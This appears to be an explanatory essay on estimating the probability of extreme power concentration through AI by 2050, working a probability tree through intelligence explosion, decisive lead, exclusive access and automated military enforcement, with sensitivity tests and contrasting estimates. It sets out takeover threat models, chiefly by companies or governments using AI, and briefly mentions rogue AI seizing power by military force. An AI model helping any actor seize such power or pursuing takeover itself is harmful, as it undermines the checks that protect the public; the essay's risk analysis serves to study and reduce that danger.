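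Forecasts of real events may be harder to keep coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about future stock returns and measured how far the answers were from the nearest coherent set. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the best model to 20 for the worst. For the best model, adding questions about two stocks together increased the distance by about 0.24 points, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. So a model that answers single questions about power concentration sensibly might still give a poor joint estimate.

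### Errors that forecasters share

Joint estimates involve a second kind of dependence, between the errors of the forecasters. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The error of an average of *n* forecasts then has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a hundred forecasters and independent errors, this is 2 points. If ρ is 0.5, it is 14 points, and no number of extra forecasters would make the average better than that of two independent ones. (The 20 points and the 0.5 are invented.)

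Recent forecasts of AI progress shared a large error. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

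Averaging forecasts can't correct the error when nearly all of them are too low. Much of the error in Todd's own early forecasts came from one uncertain input. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were all too low. Anyone else who hedged between the two trends would have made the same error.

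Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The evidence therefore supports raising estimates of how fast AI will improve, but not every later probability, such as the chance that armies automate or that courts fail to respond.

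Adding forecasters can make a group's forecasts less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots almost tied with ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

### Expert and superforecaster timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. The survey asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

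| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees such AI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest such tasks AI will complete by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The years 2050 and 2047 are conditional on the AI arriving this century. Combining the experts' medians gives an unconditional chance of only about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel, summarised in its *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error in how it had framed a question of this kind.

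The two groups' long-range dates are only three years apart, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Both groups expected AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. The record was one and a half hours when the survey opened, and by the time it closed, METR had measured a new record of just over three hours. If both groups underestimate the pace of progress, their long-range dates could agree and still be too late.

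The difference between group medians is also a poor guide to how uncertain the forecasters are. The experts' range was wide, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming the AI arrives this century. Across the same panel's earlier questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half the variation. An estimator who keeps only each person's best guess leaves out the uncertainty within each forecast.

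### Carrying the pace of progress through every stage

The pace of AI progress is a common cause of these factors, so the estimator should multiply the probabilities separately for each pace and then average the results, as in the earlier example of the software intelligence explosion. Suppose AI progress has a 30% chance of staying fast and a 70% chance of slowing. The table gives invented probabilities for four factors, each conditional on the factors above it.

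| Factor | Fast pace | Slow pace | Average, weighted 30:70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Decisive lead | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Exclusive access | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Automated enforcement | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Product | 7.2% | 0.02% | 0.33% |

Weighting the two products by 30% and 70% gives the correct answer, 2.2%. Averaging at each stage and then multiplying gives 0.33%, less than a sixth of that. This is too low because the averages in the last column still give a slow pace 70% weight after a fast takeoff and a decisive lead have occurred. By then, the chance that the pace was fast should have risen from 30% to 93%. A forecaster who updated fully at every stage would also reach 2.2%, but people tend to update too little and hesitate to give high conditional probabilities. Forecasters who are asked about each pace separately don't have to make this update themselves,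 because the calculation includes it.

In a simulation, this means drawing the pace once for each simulated future and using it at every stage.

Estimating the pace separately makes new evidence easier to use. If the estimator raised the chance of a fast pace from 30% to 50% because of Todd's findings, the joint probability would rise from 2.2% to 3.6%, and no one would have to answer the other questions again.

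## A joint estimate worked from start to finish

This example estimates the probability of extreme power concentration by 2050, using invented numbers throughout. To keep the arithmetic short, it reduces the five factors to four by combining a software intelligence explosion and a fast takeoff into one factor, which counts as present only if the explosion brings about the takeoff. A fast takeoff with another cause, such as a surge in chip supply, is counted under "no explosion". Exclusive access and automated enforcement count only if the leader has them, where the leader is the company or government furthest ahead in AI.

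### The fast route

| Step | Probability (invented) | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | 40% | 400 |
| Decisive lead, given an explosion | 50% | 200 |
| Exclusive access, given a lead | 70% | 140 |
| Automated enforcement, given an explosion | 40% | 56 |
| No effective check on the leader, given all four | 50% | 28 |

All four factors occur together in 56 futures, or 5.6%. In half of those, nothing stops the leader, so the fast route has a probability of 2.8%.

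Comparing the 5.6% with the product of the marginals requires three more probabilities. Without an explosion, a decisive lead has a 10% chance, because the same delay leaves a follower less far behind when progress is slow. Without a lead, exclusive access has a 30% chance, because a developer with close rivals loses customers if it withholds its best model. Automated enforcement has a 50% chance without an explosion, higher than the 40% with one, because slower progress leaves more time to build and deploy the machines.

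The marginal probabilities are then 40% for the explosion, 26% for the lead, 40.4% for exclusive access and 46% for automated enforcement. Their product is 1.9%, about a third of the correct figure. The lead is 1.9 times as likely after an explosion as it is overall, and exclusive access is 1.7 times as likely after a lead. Automated enforcement is only 0.87 times as likely after an explosion, which slightly offsets the other two ratios. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.9, the factor by which assuming independence understates the chance of all four.

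The tree also assumes some independence. It has no arrow to automated enforcement from either the lead or exclusive access, although a leader with superhuman advice might find it easier to get control of an army.

The 50% for the last step is easy to misjudge because it is conditional on the leader already having automated forces. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes soldiers in Ghana who seized power and later gave it back because many parts of society were dissatisfied with how they governed. The soldiers needed those people's cooperation to run the country. A leader whose machines did the work would need much less cooperation, so an estimator who pictures today's courts, strikes and protests will probably put the chance of an effective check too high.

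The 50% also averages over very different leaders. Davidson thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at much greater risk because their rulers have completed half or more of the steps. Suppose the leader is in an autocracy in 20% of these futures and in a democracy in the other 80%, and that nothing stops it 90% of the time in an autocracy and 40% of the time in a democracy. The average is then 50%. If the share of autocracies doubled to 40%, the average would be 60%.

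### Adding the other routes

Power could also concentrate without all four factors, mostly through gradual economic and political change. The invented probabilities for this are 8% in futures without an explosion and 6% in futures where an explosion happens but the fast route fails. The 6% covers cases like the fictional Apex AI, which had no robot army, and cases where someone else takes over the leader's systems.

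- Fast route: 2.8%
- Other routes without an explosion: 60% × 8% = 4.8%
- Other routes after an explosion: (40% − 2.8%) × 6% = 2.2%

The total is 9.8%, and less than a third of it comes from the fast route. Subtracting the 2.8% in the last line avoids counting the same futures twice.

The 8% has to be consistent with the rest of the tree. A leader could gain a decisive lead, exclusive access and automated forces without any explosion. If such a leader has a 50% chance of not being stopped, the probability of that path in futures without an explosion is 10% × 70% × 50% × 50%, or 1.75%. The 8% includes this path, which leaves 6.25% for everything else. A figure of 1% for other routes would have been inconsistent with the tree, because this path alone is more likely than that.

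### When an explosion becomes more likely

Suppose new evidence raises the chance of an explosion from 40% to 60%. The probability of the fast route rises by half, from 2.8% to 4.2%. Other routes without an explosion fall from 4.8% to 3.2%, and other routes after an explosion rise from 2.2% to 3.3%. The total rises only from 9.8% to 10.7%.

A future without an explosion already carries an 8% risk. A future with one carries a 12.6% risk, with 7% from the fast route and 5.6% from the other routes. Moving 20% of futures from the first group to the second raises the overall risk by 20% of the 4.6-point difference, or about 0.9 percentage points.

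If the risk without an explosion were above 12.6%, the same evidence would lower the total. Forecasts of takeoff speed are therefore much less informative about the total risk than about the fast route.

### Varying one input at a time

The next table halves each input and then raises it by half, leaving the others alone. (Exclusive access stops at 100%.)

| Input | Original value | Total if halved | Total if raised by half |
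|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 40% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Lead, given an explosion | 50% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| Exclusive access, given a lead | 70% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Automated enforcement, given an explosion | 40% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| No effective check | 50% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| Other routes, no explosion | 8% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Other routes, after an explosion | 6% | 8.7% | 10.9% |

The risk from other routes without an explosion affects the total most, but it is the input with the least evidence. Halving the probability of any of the four steps between the explosion and the outcome has the same effect, because each is a factor in the probability of the fast route. Research on these steps is most useful where the uncertainty is largest relative to the estimate, so a step that could be anywhere from 10% to 60% matters more than one between 60% and 80%.

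Jackson and colleagues suggest varying a Bayesian network's root nodes, the ones with no parents, to find which affect risk most. In this network the explosion is the only root among the four factors, and varying it changes the total less than varying any of the other three. That result alone doesn't show that the estimate is robust.

A sensitivity test also needs to move inputs together when they share a cause, because varying them one at a time understates how much the total could change. Weak courts and a passive legislature would make an effective check less likely and the other routes more likely, with or without an explosion. Raising all three of those inputs by half gives a total of 14.6%, and halving them gives 5.0%, both well outside the widest range in the table.

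### Changing the links

| Change | Fast route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Multiply the four marginals, as if independent | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Reverse the link to enforcement: 50% with an explosion, 40% without | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Add a link to enforcement: 60% once the leader has a lead and exclusive access | 4.2% | 11.1% |
| Stronger government response: 25% chance of no effective check | 1.4% | 8.5% |
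| The same response, with the risk from other routes after an explosion rising to 10% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Leave out the other routes | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Leaving out the other routes distorts the total estimate far more than any error about dependence. Treating the four factors as independent lowers the estimate for the fast route by almost two-thirds, but lowers the total by only about a sixth.

Reversing the sign of the link to automated enforcement raises the chance of all four factors occurring together from 5.6% to 7.0%. The product of the marginals falls from 1.9% to 1.8% because automated enforcement becomes slightly less likely overall. Someone who used only the marginals would therefore record a small fall in risk when the risk had risen.

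The added link leaves the overall probability of automated enforcement after an explosion at 40%, but makes it 60% where the leader has both a lead and exclusive access, and about 29% elsewhere. This changes the total as much as using 60% everywhere would, so an estimator could be right about how often armies automate after an explosion and still need to raise the estimate for the fast route by half.

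A stronger government response may only move power from the leader to the executive branch. In this tree, it stops reducing the total risk once it raises the post-explosion risk from other routes above about 9.4%.

Reversing the link between the explosion and the decisive lead is less simple. Suppose the explosion reached every developer at once, so that a lead was 10% likely with it and 50% likely without it. The fast route would drop to 0.6%, and the total would drop to 7.7% if the rest of the tree stayed the same. But a lead without an explosion is now five times as likely as before, which raises the risk from that path alone to 8.75% in futures without an explosion. The original estimate for all routes in those futures was only 8%. Adding the 6.25% for the other routes brings the risk in those futures to 15%, and the overall total rises to 11.9%. Changing one link can therefore require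 changes to parts of the tree that aren't used to calculate the fast route.

### A sceptic and a worried reader

Two people could accept the same tree but fill it in with very different numbers. Both sets below are invented.

| Input | Sceptic | Original | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Lead, given an explosion | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Exclusive access, given a lead | 50% | 70% | 80% |
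| Automated enforcement, given an explosion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| No effective check | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Other routes, no explosion | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Other routes, after an explosion | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| **Fast route** | **0.06%** | **2.8%** | **16.5%** |
| **Total** | **2.1%** | **9.8%** | **29%** |

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. The sceptic could use this argument to support low figures for automated enforcement and for the leader escaping every check. But Steckler writes about rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force, and the argument applies better to a company than to a president, who already commands an army. The sceptic would need a separate reason to think a head of government would fail.

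*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) supports the worried reader's estimates at several steps. A rapid feedback loop could turn a lead of a few months into a vast gap in capability. The leading company might then sell its AI to the police and the army, which would depend on the company they were supposed to restrain. Or it might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. In the first case, a decisive lead would itself weaken the checks on the leader, a link that the tree leaves out. The 70% for no effective check already allows for this link if the worried reader judged it with the lead in mind.

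The two readers' totals differ by a factor of 14, and their figures for the fast route differ by a factor of about 270. Each of the sceptic's five inputs on the fast route is at least a fifth of the worried reader's. The gap comes from multiplying moderate disagreements that are all in the same direction, probably because each reader's general view of how quickly the world can change influenced all five inputs.

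If both readers learned for certain that an explosion was under way, and changed nothing else, the worried reader's total would rise from 29% to 35%, while the sceptic's would rise from 2.1% to 2.4%. The sceptic still thinks every other step is unlikely, so raising any one input on the fast route to the worried reader's figure adds less than 0.3 points. Only a change to the other routes would raise the sceptic's total much. Raising them to 15% would take the total to about 15%.

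This may be why such arguments often fail to resolve the disagreement. A worried reader who convinces the sceptic that an explosion is likely barely changes the sceptic's joint estimate. But a sceptic who was surprised by an explosion should revisit the other inputs too, since the same expectation of smooth progress may have kept them all low.

The disagreement also affects which policies look worthwhile. Cotra is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance. Suppose such a law cut the chance of exclusive access, given a lead, to 20% in every estimate. The worried reader's total would fall from 29% to 18.5% and the original total from 9.8% to 8.0%. The sceptic's would fall by about 0.04 points. Cotra's other proposal, to train models to obey the law instead of the company, would affect different steps, because it would make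 automated forces harder to misuse even when the leader had sole access to them.

### A real estimate for comparison

At the end of November 2026, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gave a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people would end up controlling humanity's future. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, divides the risk by who takes power. More than half of it comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The most likely of these are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the head of a democratic government allying with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could notice the danger and intervene.

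The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what their controllers intend. If someone gave those two conditions together a 50% chance (an invented figure), the estimate would contribute 11.5 percentage points to an unconditional total, and the risk from futures where either condition fails would add to that. The limit of 25 people is also stricter than a "small group" needs to be. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

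Dividing the risk by actor shows an effect of alliances that is hard to see in the tree above. If a head of government joins forces with a leading company, the company loses its most important check, which is the government itself. If an estimator gives the company a 50% chance of escaping its government, and the government a 50% chance of escaping other checks, multiplying the two would understate the alliance's chance of success, because the company no longer has to escape its government.

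### Questions for someone else's estimate

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to record their main assumptions, their reasons, possible biases, the quality of their evidence, and how much the answer changes when a critical assumption changes. Few published estimates of power concentration include this record, so readers usually have to reconstruct it, and this list helps them do that.

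- Who would hold the power, over whom, for how long, and by what date? A coup in one country and permanent control of the world need different numbers.
- What does the headline figure take for granted? A 23% risk given superintelligence and reliable AI is not a 23% risk.
- Does the same actor hold every advantage in the chain, or does the estimate combine a company's AI with a government's army?
- For each pair of factors, did the estimator choose independence or just forget to ask? Look for at least one link that might be negative.
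- What is the risk if no explosion happens? If the estimate has no such figure, it has assumed zero.
- Do the parts fit together? Work out what the inputs imply about a branch that the estimator judged directly, as with the 1.75% and the 8% above.
- If a government stops the leader, where does the leader's power go?
- Which input moves the total most when halved, and does it have better evidence behind it than the others?
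- What single piece of news would change several inputs at once, and what would the total be if they all changed?
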